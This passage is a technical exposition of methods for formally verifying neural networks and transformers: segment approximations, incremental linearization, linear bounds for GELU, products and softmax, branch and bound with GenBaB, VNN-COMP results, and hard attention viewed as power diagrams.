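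One of their networks has three outputs and was trained on data about COMPAS, a tool that judges use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The network's error bound is about 0.17. The analysis proved that ethnicity doesn't change the label when confidence exceeds 0.999, and it found a counterexample whose confidence in the real network was 0.969. It didn't settle whether the property holds for thresholds between these two values. The proof took 171 minutes, although none of the networks had more than 50 neurons.

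For attention over a long text, an error bound of 0.94 is almost useless, because the weights lie between 0 and 1. A more accurate construction combines the scores two at a time. The logarithm of exp(a) + exp(b) equals b + log(1 + exp(a − b)), so each step needs a segment chain for only one function of one variable. For an error of 0.001, that function takes 79 equal segments between −7 and 7, plus tails. Combining 1,000 scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, takes 999 steps in ten rounds. Changing both scores in a pair by some amount changes the result by no more than that amount, so the errors from all the rounds add up to at most 0.01. Each weight is then exp(score − final result), which takes one more chain. This removes the large error, but every query position now requires 999 extra units with about 80 pieces each.

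### Products as differences of squares

The products in attention and SwiGLU also need a replacement. The identity

a · b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

turns each product into two squares, and each square has only one input. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so a chord of length h is off by at most h²/4. Chords always lie above the square, so the two errors partly cancel in the subtraction and the product is off by at most h²/16.

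If a and b lie between −4 and 4, their sum and difference lie between −8 and 8. An error of 0.01 allows segments of width h = 0.4, so each square needs 40 segments. Using segments of unequal width can't reduce that number, because the function x² has the same second derivative everywhere.

The errors add up over a dot product. With queries and keys of length 128, errors of 0.01 per product can change an attention score by 128 × 0.01 / √128, or 0.11. Keeping the score error to at most 0.01 requires 135 segments per square. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one attention head computes about 500,000 scores, which contain 64 million products, so the squares alone would far outnumber the neurons in any ReLU network mentioned so far.

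The square function has no straight tails either, so the method works only if the analyst can prove a range for a and b. RMSNorm helps because, with all its constants gᵢ equal to 1, its output has a length of at most √d for any input. Ranges estimated from sample data aren't safe. When Kern and colleagues used such ranges for a CIFAR-10 network, slight rotations and noise pushed at least one neuron out of its range on 46.7% of the test images.

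### Adding segments only where they matter

All these constructions fix the segments in advance, although a particular proof may need only a few of them. Incremental linearization starts with almost none and adds more as the search requires. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues built it into MathSAT, a constraint solver that combines logic with linear arithmetic, in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018).

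The solver first treats exp as an unknown function with a few simple properties, such as exp(x) > x + 1 for every x except zero. If this looser version of the formula has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver finds values for x and exp(x) and checks them against the true exponential. If they don't match, it excludes that point by adding a tangent if the point is below the curve or chords if it is above, then solves again.

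Take the question whether exp(x) ≤ 2x has a solution. Write y for exp(x).

1. The starting property gives y > x + 1, and the formula requires y ≤ 2x, so x must exceed 1. The solver might propose x = 2 and y = 3.5.
2. The true value of exp(2) is about 7.39, so the point lies below the curve. The tangent at 2 adds y ≥ 7.39x − 7.39, which together with y ≤ 2x limits x to at most 1.37.
3. The solver might now propose x = 1.2 and y = 2.3, but exp(1.2) is about 3.32. The tangent there adds y ≥ 3.32x − 0.66, which limits x to at most 0.50.
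4. No x is both above 1 and at most 0.50, so the formula has no solution.

Two tangents prove the claim for every real x. A fixed chain of segments couldn't do this at all, because the exponential has no straight tail on the right. The proof also requires no error bound or margin. Each added line is a true statement about the exponential, so the solver works with a looser version of the original formula throughout and never with a different function. (In practice the solver computes the lines from Taylor polynomials and rounds them to the safe side, since exp(2) has infinitely many digits.)

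*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the same loop for networks with sigmoids. Using fine segments on every neuron could make the search too large, according to the paper, because its image generators have one sigmoid per output value, 784 for digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs. The method therefore starts with one upper and one lower line per sigmoid and runs Marabou on the result. If Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, the method picks neurons whose values are off the curve and gives each a bound made of two segments that meet on the curve. It adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

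Two segments are always enough to exclude a spurious point. The paper proves this for S-shaped functions, which GELU isn't, but it also holds for GELU. Suppose the solver returns a value above GELU(p) at the input p. GELU's slope is never steeper than 1.129, so the curve stays on or below GELU(p) + 1.129 · |x − p| for every x. This V-shaped bound equals GELU(p) at p, so it excludes the returned value. An upside-down V excludes values that are too low.

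Each two-segment bound adds at most one two-way branch to the search, so 30 of them multiply the number of cases by at most 2³⁰, compared with 26⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns for a full layer of fixed chains. The size of the reduction depends on how many neurons the proof must describe accurately. The loop may never finish, since excluding one point leaves infinitely many others. When the true maximum equals the limit, as for sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) ≤ 1, the solver can keep finding new spurious points closer and closer to the curve.

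Results on general formulas are mixed. On 887 problems from the verification of physical control systems, Cimatti and colleagues used the solver MathSAT to prove that 553 had no solution, while dReal, a solver that uses the δ tolerance described earlier, did so for 392. On 681 mathematical inequalities, the counts were 210 for MathSAT and 285 for dReal.

In *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) add polynomials instead of lines in each round. Their solver proved that 954 of 2,512 problems have no solution, more than any competitor did. It was far ahead of MathSAT after ten seconds but only 44 problems ahead after 1,000 seconds. They suggest that linear bounds converge more slowly but may scale better, which would matter for networks with thousands of neurons.

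In the same comparison, with δ set to 0.001, dReal answered "δ-sat" for 558 problems, and Gallego-Hernández and colleagues proved that 226 of those have no solution. At least 40% of the "δ-sat" answers were therefore false alarms, on formulas much smaller than a transformer.

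## Linear bounds and case splits for smooth functions and products

Incremental linearization adds true statements about a curve a few at a time and runs a solver after each addition. Linear relaxation applies the same idea with less computation. It encloses every nonlinear function in a network between two linear functions from the start, then combines these into a single linear bound on the output. Because the linear functions enclose the real one, a proof that uses them holds for the original network, without the error margin needed when a fixed chain of segments approximates the function. If the bound is too loose to settle a query, the verifier splits the range of some variable and computes tighter bounds on each part.

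### Two lines around GELU

Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1. GELU curves upwards on this range, so the chord between its endpoints lies above it and every tangent lies below it. With the tangent at zero as the lower line,

0.5z ≤ GELU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.341.

The chord is furthest from the curve at z = 0, where it is 0.341 too high. This gap grows with the range of z, reaching 2 when z can be anywhere between −4 and 4.

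GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that interval, so ranges that extend past either point need additional rules. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives these rules. When the range includes zero, the chord still works as the upper line, and a binary search finds the points whose tangents stay below the curve. For the lower line, the verifier can use whichever of these tangents gives the best bound on the final output.

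ReLU needs relaxation too if its sum can take either sign. On the range from −1 to 1, its chord is 0.5z + 0.5, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound.

### Carrying the lines back to the input

The two-neuron network g(x) = GELU(x) − GELU(x − 1) shows how to combine the lines. The goal is to prove that g never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. On this range GELU(x) is at most 0.841 and GELU(x − 1) is at least −0.170, so this method proves only that g ≤ 1.011, which is not enough. The bound is loose because the two extremes occur at different inputs, x = 1 and x ≈ 0.25.

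Linear bounds keep each neuron's dependence on x. An upper bound on g needs an upper line for the first neuron, which has a plus sign, and a lower line for the second, which has a minus sign. The upper line is 0.841x. Using the tangent at −0.5 as the lower line gives g ≤ 0.709x + 0.221, which is at most about 0.93 and proves the claim. The tangent at 0 gives a tighter bound, g ≤ 0.341x + 0.5, which is at most 0.841, the maximum of g on this range.

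In a deeper network the verifier works backwards from the output. Shi and colleagues usually bound a margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of another label, and try to show that it stays positive. The margin is a linear function of the last layer's values. For a lower bound on it, the verifier replaces each nonlinear value by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative. Affine layers need no relaxation, so the verifier substitutes them exactly. Once it has worked back to the input, the bound has the form A · x + c. If each entry of x may differ from its original value in x₀ by at most ε, the margin is at least

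A · x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|).

With two inputs, coefficients 3 and −2, and ε = 0.1, for example, the last term lowers the bound by 0.5.

To draw the lines for a neuron, the verifier needs the range of the neuron's sum. It finds this range by treating the neuron as an output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Loose lines in early layers therefore widen the ranges in later layers, which makes the lines there even looser. But the method avoids the exponential computation needed to go through activation patterns.

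### Products and their four planes

Attention and SwiGLU also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose that a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂. Then a − a₁ and b − b₁ are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0 gives a plane that lies below the product, and the other three corners of the rectangle give three more planes:

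ab ≥ b₁a + a₁b − a₁b₁,

ab ≥ b₂a + a₂b − a₂b₂,

ab ≤ b₂a + a₁b − a₁b₂,

ab ≤ b₁a + a₂b − a₂b₁.

These are McCormick's planes, after the optimisation researcher Garth McCormick. With both lower planes, the gap to ab is largest at the centre of the rectangle, where it is a quarter of the product of the two ranges, (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)/4. The same holds for the upper planes. But the backward procedure needs one linear expression on each side, so it can use only one plane per side, and the gap to a single plane reaches the full product of the ranges at the far corner. For example, if a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the first lower plane is −a − b − 1. At a = b = 1 it gives −3, while ab is 1, so the gap is 4.

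The gaps add up over a dot product, as the errors of line segments do. If queries and keys have 128 entries, each with a range of width 1, the attention score can be off by 2.8 even with the better plane at every point. An error of that size can multiply the weight on a key by about 17 relative to the others.

For SwiGLU, the verifier first bounds SiLU between two lines, which gives a range for the gate, and then applies the planes to the product of the gate and the second linear map's output. RMSNorm needs separate relaxations for the squares, the square root and the division.

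### Bounds for softmax

The previous section rewrote a softmax weight in terms of score differences. For the first of n scores,

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁)).

The exponential and the reciprocal are both convex here, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds each from below. A larger sum makes the weight smaller, so an upper bound on the sum gives a lower bound on the weight, and vice versa. The exponential is always positive, but a tangent that touches it too far to the right is negative at the left end of the range, so the verifier keeps the tangent point within 1 of that end.

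Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, find tighter bounds by allowing some of them to be curved. For instance, the exponential is its own best lower bound, so a method that can handle curved constraints can use it directly instead of a tangent. They require only that lower bounds curve upwards and upper bounds curve downwards. The region between them is then convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so standard convex optimisation applies.

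Their second set of bounds starts from the logarithm of the weight,

log p₁ = s₁ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The last term is the log-sum-exp function, which curves upwards, so its negative curves downwards and can serve as its own upper bound. The verifier then applies one exponential to recover p₁ from log p₁ and bounds that exponential from above with a chord. The upper bound no longer needs a separate line for the steep exponential of each score.

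The difference is considerable even with two scores. Suppose s₂ − s₁ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The table gives the bounds on p₁ at the point where the scores are equal, so the true weight is 0.5.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Lines for the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved bounds for the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

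The first two lower bounds are poor because the chord of the exponential is 3.76 at zero, where the exponential is 1. Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never worse than the other two, and that with two scores the lower bound isn't either. With more scores, the lower bound can be worse than the curved exponential–reciprocal one, though this was rare in their numerical experiments. In some settings, the log-sum-exp bound cut the average gap by a factor of three or more.

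A method that works only with linear functions can still benefit from curved bounds by using their tangents. A tangent to a downward-curving upper bound lies above the curve, so it is also an upper bound on the weight. A tangent to an upward-curving lower bound lies below the curve, so it is also a lower bound.

### Writing the choice of plane as a ReLU

A verifier that propagates linear bounds has to choose a plane for every product in every attention head. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express this choice with a ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the lower and therefore tighter of them at any point is

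min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This expression has a bend, so it isn't linear. But replacing the ReLU by its lower line α(U₁ − U₂) gives

(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂,

which is a single plane and a valid upper bound for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 it is U₁, the plane that *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) always uses. At α = 1 it is U₂. The lower planes work the same way.

Liu and colleagues try two ways of setting α. The quick one computes the range of U₁ − U₂ and picks 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the ReLU and its lower line. The slower one adjusts all the α values by gradient descent until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive or time runs out.

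They tested both on ten sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. For each of 140 tasks per model, the verifier searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably can't alter the label. With one layer, the new planes made little difference. With six layers, the quick rule's largest provable change was at best 1.8 times the 2020 method's, and optimisation's was at best 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the best factor was about 2.7.

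The optimisation is slow. On the six-layer model for film reviews, a task took on average 11.4 seconds with the 2020 method, 12.6 seconds with the rule and 973.5 seconds with optimisation. The models were simpler than current language models, because they used ReLU in their feed-forward layers and a form of normalisation that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The gain over the 2020 method doesn't show that the new planes beat other recent verifiers. Shi and colleagues had already interpolated between the same pairs of planes and optimised the weights, but Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with that one. They did combine their planes with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues in a small test on a three-layer model. The bound on the margin improved by 0.5% with the new planes alone, 1.2% with log-sum-exp alone and 1.6% with both, so the methods are compatible, though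 the improvements were small.

The ReLU in this construction is part of the bound, not the network. Splitting it at zero would determine which plane is closer to the product, but both planes only approximate the product, so a gap of up to a quarter of the product of the two factors' ranges would remain.

### What a split achieves

When the first bound fails, the verifier can use branch and bound, a search that alternates case splits with new bounds on each part. For a ReLU with a sum z between −1 and 1, one split at zero reduces the worst chord gap from 0.5 to zero, because the function is 0 on the left and z on the right. The same split on GELU reduces the worst chord gap from 0.341 to about 0.075. Four equal pieces reduce it to 0.023, and eight reduce it to 0.006. Each further halving of the pieces divides the gap by about four, but the gap never reaches zero.

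A small network shows what this means for a proof. Let

k(x) = GELU(x) − ½ GELU(2x)

for x between −0.7 and 0.7. Its highest value is 0, at x = 0. Without splits, the chord gives GELU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.181, and the tangent at zero gives ½ GELU(2x) ≥ 0.5x, so k ≤ 0.181. After a split at zero, the right half has the chord 0.758x. The tangent to GELU with the same slope gives ½ GELU(2x) ≥ 0.758x − 0.021, so the bound falls to 0.021. The left half gives the same result by symmetry. The table continues the process with equal pieces and compares it with the same network built from ReLUs, whose output is 0 everywhere.

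| Pieces | Upper bound with GELU | Upper bound with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0015 | 0 |

Splitting the range of x into four pieces is enough to prove that k never exceeds 0.01. In fact, k never exceeds 0, but no finite number of splits can prove this, because the bound on any piece containing x = 0 is always slightly above zero. The ReLU version of this claim needs only one split. The main difference between the two kinds of network is that splitting gives exact formulas for ReLUs but only closer and closer approximations for smooth functions.

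Linear bounds on products converge more slowly. Halving the range of one factor halves the worst gap, and reducing the gap to a quarter requires splitting both factors, which makes four cases.

As with fixed chains of segments, more pieces per neuron mean many more combinations to check. In practice, many cases can be settled early, but where to split matters a great deal.

### How GenBaB chooses its splits

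Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, applies branch and bound to any function for which the verifier has linear bounds. It first tries to prove the property without splits. If that fails, it keeps a pool of unsolved subproblems, each with its own ranges for the network's intermediate values. It takes a subproblem from the pool, splits the range of one value in two and computes a new bound on the margin for each part. Parts with a positive bound are finished, and the rest go back into the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty.

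Ideally, the verifier would choose which value to split by computing the bounds that result from each candidate, but a full backward pass for each one would take too long. GenBaB estimates these bounds instead. A split directly changes the bounding lines only for functions that take the split value as an input, such as the GELU applied to a neuron's sum. GenBaB updates those lines and carries the bound back to the split value. It then skips the layers between that value and the network's input by using linear bounds, saved during the first attempt, that express the value in terms of the input. An older rule for ReLU networks stopped at the split neuron and ignored the remaining linear terms, which made it less accurate for smooth functions.

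Zero is the only sensible place to split a ReLU, but a smooth function can be split at many points, and the middle of the input range is often a poor choice. For the exponential between −2 and 2, the area between the chord and the curve is 7.8. Splitting in the middle reduces the total area to 2.27, while splitting at 0.595 reduces it to 1.74, because the curve bends most on the right.

GenBaB solves this problem in advance. For every range on a fine grid between −5 and 5, it finds the split that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines and stores the answer in a table. The verifier looks up the nearest range whenever it needs a split. Building the table took 82 seconds for a GELU network and 746 seconds for a vision transformer, and each model's table was reused for all the images tested on it.

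### How many more proofs splitting gives

Shi and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs. For each image, they tried to prove that the label stays the same when every input coordinate, scaled from 0 to 1, changes by at most 1/255. They had trained the networks to resist such changes, because proofs about ordinary networks rarely succeed unless the changes are much smaller. They removed images that basic linear bounds could already handle and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The figures below are therefore counts of fairly hard cases, with a limit of 300 seconds each.

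In the names of the feed-forward networks, 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons. ViT-1-3 is a vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens) with one layer and three attention heads. The vision transformers use ReLU in their feed-forward layers, so the verifier can also restrict its splits to those ReLUs.

| Network | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits | Most possible |
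|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | no ReLUs | 82 | 100 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | no ReLUs | 65 | 100 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | no ReLUs | 39 | 100 |
| ViT-1-3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| ViT-1-6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| ViT-2-3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| ViT-2-6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

The GELU networks give the clearest evidence that splits on smooth functions work, because they contain no ReLUs. On the smallest network, splitting raised the number of proofs from 44 to 82. Much of the gain came from choosing splits better. Splitting at the middle of the range, with the older rule for choosing neurons, gave 64 proofs. The new rule raised this to 74, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 82. But on the 4×500 network, the simplest version proved 39 cases, and neither refinement improved on that.

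The vision transformers improve even more, but mostly because of ordinary ReLU splits. On ViT-1-3, ReLU splits alone prove 47 cases, and adding splits inside attention brings the total to 49. Across the four transformers, the extra splits add seven proofs. They may matter more in a transformer with GELU or SwiGLU, which has no ReLUs to split, but these experiments didn't include one.

A separate test isolates attention better. It used 500 images for each of Wei and colleagues' networks, which have a single attention layer and classify handwritten digits.

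| Attention network | Wei and colleagues | GenBaB's verifier, no splits | GenBaB | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the medium network, splits closed most of the gap to the maximum. On the large network, the bounds of Wei and colleagues beat the other verifier only when it did not use splits. Even with splits, 250 of the 482 possible cases remained unresolved.

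Splitting also helps less when the allowed input region is larger. For a 4×100 GELU network, it raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 when inputs could change by up to 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. A larger region widens the range of every neuron, and the verifier has time to split only a few neurons.

### Cases chosen by a verifier and paths given by a program

A case in branch and bound resembles a program path. Each has a list of conditions, such as "this neuron's sum is below zero", and the cases together cover every allowed input. The resemblance is close in a ReLU network because the verifier splits exactly where the program branches. Once the verifier has split every ReLU, each case is an activation pattern.

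In a GELU network, the conditions that define the cases depend on the verifier. The network itself has no boundary at 0.595 or any other number, and two verifiers can prove the same property with quite different cases. Any range can be split again, so there is no final list of cases. The only part of the five properties that still holds is that finitely many cases exactly cover the input region at each stage of the search. On each case, the network lies between two affine functions instead of being equal to a single affine function.

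The feasibility test also becomes weaker. A condition such as z ≤ 0.3 on a neuron in the second layer describes a region of inputs with a curved boundary. The verifier represents z by its linear bounds and adds the inequality to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, without computing the region itself. It may therefore keep working on a case that no input satisfies, whereas linear programming would discard an infeasible ReLU pattern.

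Verifiers benefit from choosing their own cases because the comparisons in transformer code are often in the wrong place for a proof. For example, a verifier can ignore the loop that finds the largest attention score and split a score's range where the exponential is furthest from its linear bounds.

If a property holds with a margin over a bounded input region, then splitting the input enough times will prove it in exact arithmetic, because the linear bounds converge to the functions as the ranges shrink. Without a margin, as with k ≤ 0, the search needs a tolerance to guarantee that it ends.

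### Transformers in the verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared benchmarks with hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won the last two competitions. It ranked first of seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and first of 13 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, which deliberately uses linear bounds without splits, came ninth.

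These rankings add up scores from all the benchmarks, most of which consist of ReLU networks without attention, so they are a weak guide to performance on transformers. The transformer benchmark contains two vision transformers, with two and three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, which classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For each model, verifiers are given 100 images and have 100 seconds per image to prove that changes of up to 1/255 don't alter the label.

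Even these small models are simplified, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation, like RMSNorm, divides by a quantity that depends on the input, whereas a trained batch normalisation layer scales and shifts by constants, so it is affine and needs no relaxation. Another benchmark includes image generators that contain vision transformers and can have far more parameters, but their inputs have only five dimensions, so splitting the input itself is practical.

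The competition also shows how hard it is to check the verifiers. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but when two tools disagree, the judges accept the claimed proof unless the other tool supplies a valid counterexample. The transformer benchmark leaves out images for which an attack finds a counterexample, so, as its proposers acknowledge, it may not expose a verifier that produces false proofs. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier paper reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on a network with sigmoids. An attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the proofs appear to be wrong.

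Rounding causes further disputes. Until 2026 the judges accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Under the stricter rule that Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must meet its constraints exactly, and the judges run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the failure region by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

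## Hard attention and ReLU attention: forms of attention with finitely many pieces

The verifiers described so far keep softmax attention and bound it above and below with simpler functions. Two variants of attention have finitely many pieces themselves. Hard attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key, and ReLU attention replaces softmax with ReLU. Hard attention is a limiting case of softmax attention, so its pieces can approximate an ordinary transformer when one score is far enough above the rest.

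### Softmax at zero temperature

Softmax approaches hard attention as a parameter called the temperature, τ, goes to zero. The temperature divides every score before the exponential:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ/τ).

Ordinary attention has τ = 1. In the earlier single-number example, the tokens are 1 and 2, and their scores at the second position are 2 and 4.

| Temperature τ | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | Output |
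|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.982 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | almost 1 | almost 2 |

In the limit, the second token has all the weight and the output is 2. If two keys tie for the highest score, they share the weight equally, so the limit is the average of their values.

Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as multiplying the query matrix Q by 1/τ. A trained model with large enough weights in Q or K can therefore have nearly hard attention at the ordinary temperature.

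### Three keys in the plane

Suppose first that the keys and values are constants and only the query varies. Take the keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and leave out the scaling factor 1/√d_k, which doesn't affect which key wins. A query (a, b) then has the scores 2a, b and −a − b. Setting the scores equal in pairs gives the boundaries:

- The first and second keys tie where b = 2a.
- The second and third keys tie where a = −2b.
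- The first and third keys tie where b = −3a.

Only half of each line separates regions with different top-scoring keys, because on the other half the third key scores higher than the two that tie. The three half-lines run from the origin through (1, 2), (−2, 1) and (1, −3), and they cut the plane into three wedges, one for each key. The full lines would cut it into six wedges, one for each ranking of the three scores, but hard attention depends only on which key scores highest.

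This division of the plane is a power diagram. A power diagram divides space among a set of points, each with its own weight w. A location q belongs to the point k for which |q − k|² − w is smallest, so with equal weights it belongs to the nearest point. Now use the keys as the points and give each key a weight equal to its squared length. Then

|q − k|² − |k|² = |q|² − 2 q · k.

The term |q|² is the same for every key, so the smallest value belongs to the key with the highest score. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) uses this identity to prove that, for any fixed set of keys, the cells of hard attention form a power diagram.

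The weights favour long keys. The query (0.5, 0.9) is much closer to (0, 1) than to (2, 0), but its scores are 0.9 and 1.0, so the longer key has the higher score. If all the keys have the same length, the nearest key has the highest score. Some keys have no cell. For example, a fourth key at (0.5, 0) equals 0.4 times the first key plus 0.3 times each of the others. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be higher than all of theirs.

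Within a cell, the output is constant and equal to the winner's value vector, so adding the input through the residual connection gives an affine function. Hard attention with fixed keys and values therefore has all five properties of ReLU paths, given a rule for ties, and linear programming can test whether a cell is empty. Unlike in a ReLU network, the output jumps at cell boundaries, as it does with expert routing.

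### When the keys vary too

In a real transformer, the keys come from the same input as the queries. Let Q, K and V be identity matrices, let the first token be (2, 0), and let the second token (a, b) vary. At the second position, the score of the first key is 2a and the score of the token's own key is a² + b². The first key wins when

a² + b² < 2a, or (a − 1)² + b² < 1.

This is the inside of a circle around (1, 0). In general, the boundaries are quadratic in the input, as Su and Liu note, so the cells are not polyhedral.

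The output is still affine on each cell, though, because hard attention copies the value vector Vxⱼ of the highest-scoring token, which is linear in the input even when every token varies. Residual connections and ReLU layers also keep the pieces affine. A transformer with hard attention, ReLU feed-forward layers and no normalisation is therefore affine on every cell, however many blocks it has. The queries and keys in later blocks are also affine on each cell, so their scores are quadratic and the boundaries never exceed degree two.

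Such a model loses only two of the five properties, the polyhedral cells and the fast feasibility test. To check whether a pattern of winners is possible, we have to solve a system of quadratic inequalities. In general, that is no easier than solving polynomial inequalities of any degree, because extra variables let us express higher powers using only quadratic equations. For example, y = x² and z = xy give z = x³.

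### Counting the regions

Su and Liu count linear regions in a simplified setting they call conditioned. In every block they fix the keys and values and let only one query token's vector vary. They also leave out normalisation and use ReLU in the feed-forward layers, so the network has polyhedral cells.

When only the last token's vector varies, a model that generates text comes close to this setting. Earlier positions can't attend to the last one, so their keys and values stay constant in every block. But the last token attends to itself, and its key varies, so its score with itself is again quadratic. If earlier tokens vary too, as when a query allows changes anywhere in a prompt, the count doesn't apply.

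With N tokens, one head has at most N cells. A block with H heads has at most Nᴴ cells, one for each combination of winning tokens. In a space with few dimensions, most combinations are impossible. In the plane, each head contributes at most N half-lines from the origin, so H heads cut the plane into at most HN wedges. With four heads and three tokens, that is at most 12 cells instead of 3⁴ = 81. In d dimensions, once H is at least d, the count grows no faster than (HN)ᵈ⁻¹.

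The feed-forward layer then cuts each cell into further pieces, at most a fixed number that doesn't depend on N. Each later block can cut all the existing pieces again, so L blocks raise the count to the power L. For fixed sizes of the other parts, the largest possible number of linear regions therefore grows as

N^(min(H, d−1)·L).

The upper bound assumes that no boundary of a later block covers an entire cell. To show that networks can reach this growth rate, Su and Liu construct weights that do. The idea is easiest to see with one head, the query (s, 1) and the keys (pⱼ, −pⱼ²/2), where the numbers pⱼ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The score is

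s·pⱼ − pⱼ²/2 = s²/2 − (s − pⱼ)²/2,

so the winner is the pⱼ closest to s, and the head cuts the range of s into N intervals. The value vectors then shift a piece of every interval to the same place, and the ReLU layer stretches it over the original range. The next block can cut that range into N intervals again. With three keys, this gives at least 3 regions after one block, 9 after two and 27 after three.

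In a model of realistic size, the ReLUs may produce more cases than attention does. With 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, one block has at most 1,000³², or 10⁹⁶, combinations of winners for the varying query. A layer of 4,096 ReLUs has up to about 10¹²³³ on/off patterns. Su and Liu's formula treats the number of ReLU patterns as a constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the text. The formula describes the worst possible weights, so it doesn't predict how many regions a trained model has.

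### The error of treating softmax as hard

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the key with the largest weight is the same at every temperature, and so are the boundaries where that key changes. Inside the cells formed by these boundaries, however, the other keys still have some weight.

Suppose the winner's score is at least g above each of the other N − 1 scores, and divide the numerator and denominator of softmax by the exponential of the winner's score. The winner's term becomes 1, and each of the others becomes at most e⁻ᵍ. Their sum R is at most (N − 1)e⁻ᵍ, and their share of the total weight is R/(1 + R), which is smaller than R. The losing keys together therefore hold at most

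(N − 1)e⁻ᵍ

of the weight. Setting this to 1% gives g = ln(100(N − 1)).

| Tokens N | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap that keeps the rest at or below 1% | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 18.4 |

These gaps are in the scaled scores that enter softmax. At 1,000 tokens, the top key needs about 100,000 times the weight of any other key. The bound is for the worst case, in which all the other keys tie for the second-highest score. If only ten of them score 7 below the top key and the rest score 20 below it, the other keys together get about 0.9% of the attention weight, even at 1,000 tokens.

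If every value vector is within D of the winner's, the outputs of softmax and hard attention differ by at most D(N − 1)e⁻ᵍ. With D = 10 and 1% of the weight on the other keys, the error is at most 0.1. Su and Liu also show that, without the scaling factor, the derivative of the output with respect to the query is at most 2DK(N − 1)e⁻ᵍ, where K is the largest distance between the winning key and any other key. Far from a boundary, softmax attention is therefore close to hard attention in both value and slope.

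Near a boundary the bound is useless. The three-key example shows both cases:

| Query | Scores | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6, 1, −4 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 1.0, 0.9, −1.4 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 |

With three keys, a gap of 5.3 guarantees the winner at least 99% of the attention weight. The queries for which the first two keys' scores differ by less than that form a strip about 4.7 wide along the line b = 2a. So the parts of the cells where the approximation is accurate don't cover the whole space. A proof could use the hard approximation, with the error bound added, wherever the gap is provably large, but it would need another method, such as linear bounds, inside the strips.

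### How concentrated attention is in trained models

The entropy of a head's weights, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, measures how widely the head spreads its attention. It is 0 for hard attention and log n for equal weights on n tokens. If one key holds 99% of the weight, the entropy is at most about 0.17 nats (0.25 bits), even for 100,000 tokens.

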